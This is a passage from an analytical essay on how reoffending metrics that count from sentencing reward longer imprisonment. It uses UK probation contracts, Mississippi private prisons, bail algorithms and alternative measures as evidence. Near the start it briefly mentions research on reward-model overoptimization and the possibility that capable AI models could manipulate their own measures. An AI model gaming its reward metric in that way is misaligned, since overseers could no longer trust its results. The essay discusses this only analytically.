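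Four of the nine proxies in these experiments did not fail, including one that rewarded a video-game plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Whether a program has failed also depends on what the researchers define as the true goal. In the insulin simulation, larger models reduced the patient's health risk but increased spending on insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the perspective of a patient who wanted the lowest expected cost. Another patient might be happy with the result. Sentencing has the same difficulty when people disagree about what prison is for.

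The comparison with these programs doesn't apply to the tools most courts use, because a fixed statistical model doesn't try out longer sentences and keep the ones that improve the success metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned in 2022 that its findings might no longer hold once models became capable enough to manipulate their own measures, but a risk formula will not acquire that ability, however many defendants it scores.

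People or a different kind of software must do any searching for a better figure. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" for any search that tends towards decision rules with higher proxy scores, and a government can do this slowly. If a state reviewed its sentencing policy every few years and kept whichever version had the lowest three-year count from sentencing, it would drift towards longer terms even if nobody wanted that. Unlike a training run, this would take decades, and voters, judges and researchers would have many chances to notice.

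### Paying probation companies for less reoffending

In 2013 the Ministry of Justice began a reform of probation in England and Wales that tied companies' income to reoffending. The ministry created 21 Community Rehabilitation Companies to supervise people who posed a low or medium risk of harm, and eight mainly private suppliers ran the companies from February 2015. A public body, the National Probation Service, supervised those who posed a higher risk.

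According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to community rehabilitation company contracts*, the companies could earn at most £567 million through payment by results, or 18 percent of their projected payments. That share was due to rise from 6 percent in 2015–16 to 28 percent in 2020–21.

The ministry tracked both the share of people who reoffended and the average number of reoffences per reoffender. Once someone has reoffended, another nine offences don't change the share. If the ministry tracked only the share, a company would therefore do best to concentrate on people who were close to staying out of trouble and neglect the most prolific offenders. Tracking the average number of reoffences gives the company a reason to keep working with prolific offenders.

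The two measures moved in opposite directions. The table's national data come from the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) and cover all adult offenders, including those not on probation. The last column is the product of the two measures and is approximate because the reoffending share is adjusted.

| Group | Share who reoffended | Reoffences per reoffender | Reoffences per 100 offenders |
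|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2011 | 30.6% | 3.3 | 101 |
| Early 2015, as the companies took over | 28.1% | 3.7 | 104 |
| Early 2017 | 28.1% | 4.0 | 112 |

Between 2011 and 2017, the share of offenders who reoffended fell by 2.5 percentage points, while reoffences per reoffender rose by 22 percent. The total number of reoffences still fell by about 33,800 because there were fewer offenders. An official could have used the same records to report a success or a failure.

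The payment scheme does not explain the rise in reoffences well, because more than half of the rise, and all of the net fall in the share, came before the companies took over. The National Audit Office links the rise to a longer trend towards prolific offenders. People with at least 15 previous offences made up 23 percent of adults convicted or cautioned in the year to June 2008 and 35 percent ten years later. Reoffences per reoffender also rose in five of the seven regions of the National Probation Service. The companies did no better, and 19 of the 21 had statistically significant increases in 2016–17 compared with 2011.

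There is better evidence that targets distorted the companies' help for people leaving prison. Government auditors found that the companies were good at completing the required processes but weak at providing a good service. The Chief Inspector of Probation concluded that they focused on contractual targets instead of people's needs, and that ending the service would make a negligible difference. This is a Goodhart effect on the targets for completing tasks, not on the reoffending figure.

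The payments tied to reoffending may have been too weak an incentive to distort the companies' behaviour much. Results took two years to arrive, and reoffending also depended on housing, jobs and drug treatment, which the companies didn't control. By March 2018 the companies faced losses of £294 million over the life of their contracts. When the ministry agreed to end the contracts early, it also limited what the companies would owe under payment by results, a concession worth £114.8 million. A financial penalty has less effect if companies expect the government to reduce it.

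The case also provides little evidence about longer incarceration, because courts chose the sentences. Supervisors had some influence over time at risk through recalls to prison, and the number of people recalled for breaching their release conditions rose by 47 percent between January 2015 and September 2018. A recall could have helped a company's figures, since it takes a person out of the community and the breach itself isn't a reoffence. But the National Audit Office attributes the increase to the extension of supervision to people serving less than 12 months, and reports no evidence that companies used recalls to improve their results.

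### Paying private prisons for occupied beds

Private prison operators in Mississippi had more influence over how long people stayed in custody, but the state paid them by the day for each occupied bed, not for low reoffending. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) covers 26,593 prison terms that began between 1996 and 2004, with original sentences of one to six years. About 19 percent of the men spent time in a private prison.

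Directly comparing men in private and public prisons would be misleading, because those in private prisons were younger and had longer sentences. Mukherjee therefore used the opening, expansion and closure of private prisons to estimate their effect on time served. The state filled new private beds within two weeks, so a man's chance of going to a private prison depended partly on how many beds opened during his sentence. If those openings affected time served only by moving men into private prisons, the effect can be estimated by comparing men who had more beds open during their sentences with men who had fewer.

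Men in private prisons served about 90 extra days. A state parole board decided when to release them, but it considered their behaviour in prison, which gave the operators some influence. In private prisons, 46 percent of men had a recorded breach of the rules, compared with 18 percent in public ones. Much of that gap disappeared when Mukherjee adjusted for the men's characteristics, but some of it remained. The extra days used up half of what the state had expected to save by using private prisons.

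The result is consistent with a financial incentive to keep people longer, but it doesn't prove that operators issued false or trivial citations. The operators paid guards $35,000 a year, compared with $50,000 in public prisons, and Mukherjee also considers whether understaffing or poor conditions led to more breaches. The operators would still have profited from the longer stays, so they had less reason to fix the problem.

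Mukherjee found no clear effect on new felonies within three years of release. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 5.7 percent fall to a 9.1 percent rise. Some earlier research implies that 90 more days in prison would lower reoffending by about 3 percent, and other work implies a small increase. Mukherjee's estimate is too imprecise to rule out either.

Measuring reoffending from the date of sentencing would have made the delay in release look useful. For someone who averages 0.3 recorded offences a year while free and serves two years, 90 extra days in prison would lower the chance of a recorded offence within three years of sentencing from 26 to 20 percent, even with no change in behaviour. An operator whose income depended on that figure would have had another reason to delay release.

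The probation companies' income depended on reoffending, but they couldn't lengthen sentences, while the Mississippi prisons could delay release but earned nothing from a lower reoffending rate. Together, the cases make it plausible that an organisation with both the power and the incentive to keep people in prison longer would do so, and the Mississippi case is the stronger evidence.

### If the law wants incapacitation

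A defender of the metric can accept everything above and still deny that it has failed. Protecting the public is a lawful reason for prison, and the main federal sentencing statute in the US requires courts to consider the need "to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant". Prison also prevents real crimes. In Ohio, a year of incarceration prevented about one new charge for every three people imprisoned. If legislators want fewer victims, a low count during custody is what they asked for, and it is a loophole only if they wanted something else.

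The judge Jed Rakoff, writing in The New York Review of Books, rejects incapacitation as an aim because he considers it fundamentally unfair to lengthen a sentence for crimes that someone has not committed. His objection is to incapacitation itself, so it would apply equally to a perfect metric. Someone who accepts the aim needs different reasons to reject the count.

The objection that counting this way confuses prevention with reform has little force against a legislature that wants only incapacitation, because a burglary that didn't happen is a benefit whether the burglar was reformed or locked up. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the legislature has made the middle of the causal chain its goal, so acting on it is no longer a mistake. The objection still applies to claims about what prison does to people. A prison service can't use a count that starts at sentencing to show that its education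 programme works, and a judge who reads the low figure as evidence of rehabilitation has misunderstood it.

A second reply is that the count leaves out offences after the follow-up period. This is a valid objection, but how much it matters depends on how prison affects later offending. A person robbed in the fourth year is as much a victim as one robbed in the second, so a legislature that wants to protect the public should count both. If prison makes people more likely to offend after release, the later harm could outweigh the earlier protection. But the studies from North Carolina, Ohio and Virginia found that prison's effect on offending after release was close to zero. Where that is true, the offences prevented during custody remain a net gain.

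Critics of long sentences may overlook that a three-year count also leaves out the offences prison prevents after the third year. For a person who would commit 0.3 recorded offences a year, three years in prison prevents 0.9 offences and ten years prevents three. Both sentences get a perfect score on the count, though a legislature that cared only about incapacitation would see a large difference between them. The count can therefore give too little weight to long-term danger as well as reward prison too readily, so it isn't an accurate measure even of incapacitation.

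The reply that the count leaves out the cost of custody survives in full. Mukherjee's model of how a state should decide on release shows why. Let R be the expected cost to society of a prisoner's offences per day if released immediately, β the amount by which that cost falls with each day since the original offence, and C the daily cost of prison. The state minimises its total costs by releasing the person after

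s* = (R − C)/β

days, within the limit of the court's sentence. At that point, another day in prison costs as much as the crime it would prevent. If R is $100, β is 5 cents and C is $60, release comes after 800 days. If the state treats prison as free, it comes after 2,000. This calculation aims only to prevent crime at the least cost, with no role for retribution, and it still gives the wrong answer without C. Adding the value of the prisoner's liberty to C would bring release earlier still.

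Legislatures that favour incapacitation already act as though custody has downsides. They set maximum sentences, and Mississippi's legislature required private prisons to be at least 10 percent cheaper than public ones. Rakoff writes that, in his experience, few judges were comfortable imposing the maximum sentence that incapacitation logically implies, especially for nonviolent crimes or people who might be rehabilitated.

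## Metrics that do not reward longer incarceration

Counting new offences from the date of sentencing favours prison because people in custody have less time to offend. The most direct fix is to divide the count by the time people spent out of custody.

### Offences per year at risk

An agency can add up a group's recorded offences and divide by the years its members spent free:

rate = recorded offences / years at risk

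The table applies this to the earlier example, in which everyone starts at 0.3 recorded offences a year and each year in prison raises that rate by 20 percent. Each group has 100 people, and the count covers the three years after sentencing.

| Years served | Years free, whole group | Recorded offences | Offences per year free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 200 | 72 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 100 | 43 | 0.43 |
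| 3 | 0 | 0 | No rate |

The plain three-year figure made prison look better with each year served, but the rate of offences per year of freedom shows the harm. The last group has no rate because its members were not free during the three years. If the agency follows them for a year after release, it will record about 52 offences in 100 years of freedom, a rate of 0.52. The rate still can't be calculated for people who are never released, because they have no years of freedom to divide by.

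The agency needs the dates each person entered and left custody, including recalls and detention before trial, and the date of every new offence. Das and Butts (2026), in *Recidivism*, a report from John Jay College in New York, ask whether two arrests within 12 months are the same as one arrest within six. Both give a rate of two arrests per year at risk. But three arrests in one month of a year and three spread evenly across the year also give the same annual rate, and a judge might reasonably see those cases differently.

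Reoffending rates per year of freedom can make prison look worse than it is when the groups compared have been free for different lengths of time, because people who reoffend tend to do so early. In the Ministry of Justice's data for England and Wales, 29 percent of people reoffended in the first year. Of those who had not, 13 percent did so in the second year, and 8 percent of the remainder did so in the third. In a three-year count from sentencing, someone who leaves prison after two years is counted only for the first and riskiest year of freedom, while someone on probation is counted for all three. A fair comparison uses the first year of freedom for both groups.

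A pooled rate also falls when courts imprison the most active offenders. Suppose 50 people each commit 0.5 recorded offences a year when free and another 50 each commit 0.1. With everyone on probation for three years, the rate is 90 offences in 300 person-years of freedom, or 0.30. If a court imprisons the first 50 for two of those years, the rate is 40 offences in 200 person-years, or 0.20, although nobody offends less often when free. Averaging the two groups' rates with equal weight gives 0.30 in both cases.

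The effect of ageing is harder to remove. An algorithm that minimised the reoffending rate after release would still favour very long sentences, because people tend to reoffend less as they get older, unless it compared each released person with a similar person of the same age who had been free.

### Custody as a competing event

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. It starts from the people still at risk. In each period the analyst calculates the *hazard*, the share of people arrested among those who began the period free and without a new arrest. If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of getting through all the periods without an arrest is

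(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ)

Suppose a prison releases 100 people. Police arrest 20 of them in the first year. At the end of that year, officers return another 20 to custody for missing appointments, and they stay there. Of the 60 who are left, police arrest 12 in the second year. The hazard is 20 percent in both years.

The simple two-year rate is 32 percent, which counts the 20 people in custody as successes. *Censoring* removes them from the group at risk on the day they return to custody. The estimated chance of an arrest is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 percent. This is the rate that would have occurred if nobody had returned to custody, assuming those who did were as likely to offend as the rest. The analyst can also treat custody as a *competing event*, a separate outcome that prevents the one under study. The results then show the shares of people who were arrested, returned to custody,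 or had neither happen, which add up to 100 percent.

| | Officers return 20 people to custody | Officers return 60 people to custody |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rate of arrest | 32% | 24% |
| Estimate with censoring | 36% | 36% |
| Custody as a competing event: arrested | 32% | 24% |
| Custody as a competing event: returned to custody | 20% | 60% |
| Custody as a competing event: neither | 48% | 16% |

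The competing-event method needs no assumption about what people in custody would have done, but its arrest figure falls as custody rises, just like the simple rate. It helps only if officials also report the custody figure and treat more custody as a worse outcome. If follow-up starts at sentencing, a prison term that lasts the whole period would appear as 0 percent arrested and 100 percent in custody, so readers could at least see that fewer arrests came with more custody.

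Censoring avoids that fall, but it is accurate only if officers choose whom to return without regard to risk. Suppose the 20 people they return each had a 50 percent chance of an arrest in the second year, and the other 60 each had a 10 percent chance. Censoring the 20 lowers the second-year hazard from 20 to 10 percent and the two-year estimate from 36 to 28 percent. Officers could therefore lower the estimate by returning the people most likely to offend.

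*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) used both methods on the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, to test whether Black and white defendants with the same risk level were rearrested at different times. The study followed 8,690 defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody without a new offence, or the end of the data. In the low-risk group, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often, and the difference became detectable after about nine months. When the study treated custody as a competing event, a gap in rearrests of up to 6.5 percentage points remained, and there was no detectable racial difference in returns to custody. Different use of custody therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. The study did not compare sentences, where the two methods could disagree much more because courts choose prison partly by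 risk.

### Effects in custody and after release

Better rates still describe how much people offend, when a court choosing a sentence needs to know what difference the sentence makes. Let r₀ be the person's yearly rate of recorded offences without prison, r₁ the rate after release, S the years served and T the years since sentencing. Compared with probation, prison changes the expected number of offences by

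−r₀S + (r₁ − r₀)(T − S)

The first term is the number of offences that custody prevents, and the second is the change in offences after release. The table shows both over ten years, again assuming that prison raises the rate by 20 percent for each year served.

| Years served | Prevented in custody | Added after release | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.06 | +0.46 |
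| 3 | 0.90 | 1.53 | +0.63 |

The first term needs only a good prediction of r₀, while the second needs a causal estimate. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe this combination for decisions in general. Counterfactual risk models help estimate r₀, and comparisons between judges or around guideline cut-offs help estimate r₁ − r₀. But those comparisons produce averages for people whose sentence was in doubt, so a court would rarely have a reliable estimate for the person in front of it. It is more realistic to aim for an estimate for a broad group, with its margin of error. Rose and Shem-Tov relied on such group estimates when they simulated exchanging long sentences for a larger number of short ones.

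If incapacitation and rehabilitation were reported separately, no one could present incapacitation as rehabilitation, but an official could still add the two figures and choose the sentence with the best total. Where the effect after release is close to zero, as it was in North Carolina, Ohio and Virginia, every extra year in prison improves the total.

### A price or a limit

A developer can fix the total amount of imprisonment and let the algorithm decide only how to distribute it, rather than deduct from the algorithm's score for each prison year. When caseloads don't change, the two methods are nearly the same. Among the 300 hypothetical defendants described earlier, 100 each have a 5, 20 or 60 percent chance of reoffending if released, and detention prevents all of it. The algorithm detains the 60 percent group under a limit of 100 detentions, and also under any deduction above 0.2 and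 below 0.6.

The penalty and the limit produce different results when the number of defendants changes. If the number doubles, a penalty of 0.3 per detention leads to 200 detentions, while the limit holds detentions at 100 and leaves half of the 60 percent group free. If the number halves, the penalty leads to 50 detentions, but an algorithm with only a limit fills all 100 places by also detaining the whole 20 percent group, because its metric does not reward leaving places empty.

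A limit on prison years can also produce very unequal sentences if the metric still counts people who reoffend rather than offences. Suppose a court has 100 prison years to distribute among 100 identical people who each average 0.3 recorded offences a year when free. Sentencing each person to one year gives a three-year reoffending rate of 45 percent. Sending 33 people to prison for three years and one person for one year, with the other 66 on probation, gives about 40 percent. Custody prevents 30 offences under either plan. The second plan scores better only because 33 people are in prison for all three years and cannot be counted as reoffending. Counting offences would remove that advantage.

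### Missed court dates in New York

The best-known study that holds the amount of detention fixed concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 who faced a release decision. They trained a model to predict outcomes from age, current charge and criminal record. In the main results for New York, "crime" means failure to appear in court, because state law required judges to consider only that risk.

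Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants. In the simulation, the algorithm ranked everyone by predicted risk and released the same share, starting with the safest. Failures to appear fell by about 25 percent. When Kleinberg and colleagues instead kept failures to appear at the judges' level, the share of defendants in jail fell from 26.4 to 15.4 percent, a reduction of 42 percent. In data on felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the outcome also included rearrest, the corresponding reductions were 19 and 25 percent.

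The researchers estimated what jailed people would have done if released from the outcomes of similar people whom judges did release. They then tested a worst case, assuming that everyone the most lenient fifth of judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. Under that assumption, the algorithm would still reduce failures to appear by about 14 percent at an unchanged jail rate, which is 58 percent of the original improvement. The reduction in the number of people jailed would be about 19 percent, or 44 percent of the original reduction. These gains are still large, provided that judges follow the algorithm.

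Much of the improvement at a fixed jail rate came from jailing high-risk defendants whom judges had released. Judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants, and 56 percent of those released missed court. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would also have reduced total rearrests by 11 percent.

A fixed jail rate limits how many people are jailed but not how many days they spend there. If the people the algorithm adds to jail have slower cases than the people it releases, the jail population could grow while the rate stays the same. The simulation also doesn't determine what the rate should be, so a city that jails too many people would continue to do so under a fixed rate.

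Kleinberg and colleagues warn against applying the result to sentencing. The danger is what they call *omitted payoff bias*, where an algorithm beats judges on the outcome it predicts but does worse on others that judges care about. They chose to study bail because the law limits what a judge may consider, and because the effect of jail on missed court dates is already known. A sentence also has to reflect deterrence, retribution and remorse, which data like theirs does not measure. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge therefore may not choose better sentences.

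### Setting the price

One way to choose how much weight a metric gives to the harm of jailing someone is to infer it from judges' decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues looked at whom judges began to jail as they became stricter, and estimated that the judges' thresholds for jailing lay between a 31 and a 40 percent chance of a missed court date. If so, judges treat jailing one person as about as bad as 0.31 to 0.40 missed court dates. But the researchers call part of the calculation somewhat arbitrary, and the inference works poorly if judges misjudge risk, and the study's main finding is that they do. Using this weight would also build current practice into the algorithm, even if the weight was added because current practice is too harsh.

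A metric can also start from the cost of incarceration. Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, puts American spending on prisons and jails at more than $80 billion a year for about 2.3 million people, or roughly $35,000 each. An estimate of the indirect costs, at over $500 billion, adds about $217,000 each. If a legislature values preventing one recorded offence at $100,000, incapacitation justifies spending $35,000 a year on prison when the person would otherwise commit more than 0.35 recorded offences a year. With the indirect costs included, the threshold is about 2.5. Choosing which harms to count can therefore matter more than any improvement in the prediction. Slobogin also cites cost-benefit studies of five state prison systems in which incapacitation alone justified the expense for people at the 80th percentile of risk, but apparently not for those below the median.

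Neither figure directly includes the value of the prisoner's liberty. Using lost wages to measure that value would make it cheaper to imprison poor people than rich ones, so the price used in public policy should be the same for everyone. Surveys could help set that price, but people disagree widely about punishment.

Since the price is a value judgement, the company that builds the tool is a poor choice to set it. A legislature, or a sentencing commission answerable to one, could publish a price, explain what it includes and revise it in public. This wouldn't guarantee a good price, because legislators face the same pressure that Slobogin notes for elected judges and prosecutors, who have reason to avoid looking soft on crime. But if a low price led to longer sentences, voters could at least trace them to the published price.

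### Ranges set by desert

Slobogin would limit what the algorithm can decide. The legislature would set a sentence range for each crime according to what offenders deserve. A board of experts would then release each person after the minimum sentence unless a validated risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Even then, the board should prefer treatment or monitoring in the community if that would protect the public well enough. Probation and parole officers could return someone to custody only if the person's risk category changed, not for a missed appointment alone.

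The proposed ranges are 10 to 30 years for aggravated murder, three to 10 for rape and armed robbery, one to five for aggravated assault, one to three for burglary, and up to one year for a typical low-level drug sale. Except for aggravated murder, the time might not have to be served in prison. The idea comes from *limiting retributivism*, which the criminologist Norval Morris proposed in the 1970s. On this view, what an offender deserves sets the outer limits of a sentence, and other aims determine where it falls between them.

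The narrower the range, the more protection this offers. With a range of one to three years for burglary, a mistaken score can add two years to someone's sentence. Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth, who think punishment should follow desert closely, would allow variations of perhaps 5 to 10 percent for some purposes and none for prevention. Ten percent of a two-year sentence is about ten weeks. Slobogin replies that nobody can measure desert that precisely. In a survey he ran with Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, the sentences people chose for stealing a pie ranged from nothing to four years, even with the most extreme answers excluded. This is a good argument against using desert to justify narrow ranges, but wide ranges also increase the harm a wrong prediction can do. Starting at the minimum reduces that danger for everyone the tool doesn't flag.

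The flags may be more reliable here than before trial. Where 3 percent of people commit violence, Pollanen's figures for COMPAS imply that about 12 percent of flags are right. Among the American prisoners whom Durose and colleagues followed for five years after release, 28.6 percent were arrested for a violent offense. If a tool separated people equally well in that group, 63 percent of its flags would correctly predict a violent arrest. Over a third of the people held past the minimum would still be held for predicted violence that never appears in arrest records.

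Critics also distrust parole boards. Kevin Reitz, another law professor, argues that much of American prison growth since the 1990s occurred in states where boards controlled release and increasingly refused it. Slobogin answers that legislatures in those states had made many prisoners ineligible for parole, and that such states have since led in reducing imprisonment. Under the proposal, a board would have to release anyone not shown to be high risk, removing much of the discretion Reitz describes. Whoever sets the cut-off for "high risk" and the legislature that sets the minimum sentence would then have the incentive instead.

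### Scores that can only shorten custody

A court could instead allow a low score to reduce a sentence but forbid a high score from increasing one. Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders had roughly this purpose. Many offenders could benefit from such a rule, since the tool rated 63 percent of drug offenders and 43 percent of those convicted of larceny or fraud as low risk, according to Slobogin.

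The one-way rule is difficult to enforce because nobody sees the sentence that a judge would have chosen without the score. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, a paper on medical models, describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases and some also saw a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent for affluent defendants but raised it from 45.8 to 61.2 percent for poorer ones. The rule would forbid the increase, but a judge who had seen the score could still impose the longer sentence and give another reason. Showing judges only low scores wouldn't help, because they could infer that a withheld score was high.

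Starting sentences may also gradually rise if judges or legislators expect discounts. Published guideline sentences, fixed before anyone calculates a score, would make both problems easier to detect.

### Refusing to lengthen sentences by forecast

Some philosophers argue that a court should never lengthen a sentence because of a forecast, however accurate. ProPublica described such a case. In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's COMPAS risk scores, rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison.

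Retributivists object that punishment should match the offence. A forecast that Zilly would steal again does not make the lawnmower more valuable or the theft more blameworthy. Some facts that raise a score, such as a parent's imprisonment or a childhood in foster care, may even make a person less blameworthy. A conceptual version of the argument is that legal punishment must respond to a crime already committed. The additional year responds to a predicted one, so on this view it isn't punishment and no theory of punishment can justify it.

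The critics' reply to people who judge punishment by its results is that longer terms deter little crime, that harm after release can cancel out what custody prevents, and that the money would achieve more elsewhere. This is the weaker part of their case, because the studies from North Carolina, Ohio and Virginia did not find that later harm cancelled out the benefit of custody. Someone who cares only about results therefore can't dismiss longer terms for high-risk people without counting custody itself as a harm or expense.

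The retributive argument is stronger, but limiting retributivism is an obstacle to it. If one year and three years are both deserved for a burglary, a court that chooses three because of risk has not exceeded what the burglar deserves. The critic can reply that a deserved maximum only permits the extra two years, and that the court's reason for imposing them is a future crime. The two sides disagree about whether a permitted punishment also needs a reason based on past conduct, and data on reoffending can't settle that.

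Critics of this kind can still accept risk scores for deciding who gets therapy or closer supervision. Under their position, the algorithm would no longer contribute to longer sentences, but judges could still rely on their own predictions, and a ministry could still judge its sentencing policy by a reoffending count.

### Desistance, work, health and victims

Every fix described so far still uses reoffending as the main outcome. Das and Butts want agencies to record success as well as failure, beginning with *desistance*, the gradual process of giving up crime. They cite a 2022 report from the National Academies, scientific advisers to the American government, for the view that researchers can track desistance by whether a person offends less often or less seriously. By that standard, a former armed robber who commits a minor offence has had a setback but may still be improving. A yes-or-no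 measure of reoffending records the same failure as it would for another armed robbery. The legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, whom Das and Butts quote, worries that officials who rely on such measures will undervalue programmes that help people make progress.

A metric based on desistance can still reward prison. Das and Butts list the absence of new arrests among their positive indicators, and a person in prison has no new arrests in the community. A measure of desistance therefore has to track how people behave when free, and account for time at risk just as carefully.

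Custody lowers a score based on employment and stable housing if the count begins at sentencing, because people in prison have neither an ordinary job nor a home of their own. If the count begins at release, an agency could raise its score by delaying the release of people least likely to find work. These outcomes can capture effects that recidivism misses. The Virginia study found no lasting change in recidivism but a 12 percent fall in home ownership. But an algorithm that chose sentences by expected employment would be lenient with people who already had good prospects. Measuring health requires records from both prison and the community, since some people first receive treatment in custody and others get worse there.

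Victim surveys would capture crimes the police never learn of, and would measure harm rather than police activity. But they measure a whole area and can rarely connect a crime to a particular offender's sentence. Household surveys also miss assaults in prison, so if an area imprisons more people, the figures leave out the violence between them unless researchers survey prisoners too.

Desistance is hard to track in practice. Das and Butts point out that it requires identifiable records from health, education, housing and employment agencies, which are not used to sharing them and may face legal risks if they give them to the justice system. Researchers can ask people about their own offending, which also reveals crimes the police never learned of, but someone under supervision has good reason to lie. If an agency measures five outcomes, somebody must also decide how much each one counts.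 Reporting them separately avoids hiding that decision in a single score.

### Incentives that remain

| Metric or rule | What it corrects | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Share reoffending, from sentencing | Nothing | Prison terms as long as the follow-up period |
| Share reoffending, from release | Gives released people equal follow-up | Never releasing the riskiest; releasing people when they are older |
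| Offences per year at risk | Lost time at risk | Long terms, because of ageing; holding active offenders, if the rate is pooled |
| Survival model with censoring | Stops counting people in custody as successes | Returning the riskiest people to custody |
| Custody as a competing event | Shows custody next to arrests | More custody, if officials quote only arrests |
| Separate effects in custody and after release | Distinguishes prevention from changed behaviour | More custody, if officials add the effects and ignore its cost |
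| Price on a prison year | Counts custody as a harm | Long terms, if the price is too low |
| Fixed total of imprisonment | Stops growth in custody | Filling every place; giving a few people very long terms |
| Range set by desert | Caps the damage a score can do | Extra time up to the maximum; raising the range itself |
| Scores that only shorten custody | Forbids increases based on risk | Higher starting sentences; increases that judges explain in other ways |
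| No longer sentences based on forecasts | Removes the score as a reason for more prison | Judges' own unrecorded predictions |
| Employment and housing | Counts some of what prison destroys | Leniency for people with good prospects |
| Surveys of victims | Includes unreported crime | More custody, if the survey leaves out prisoners |
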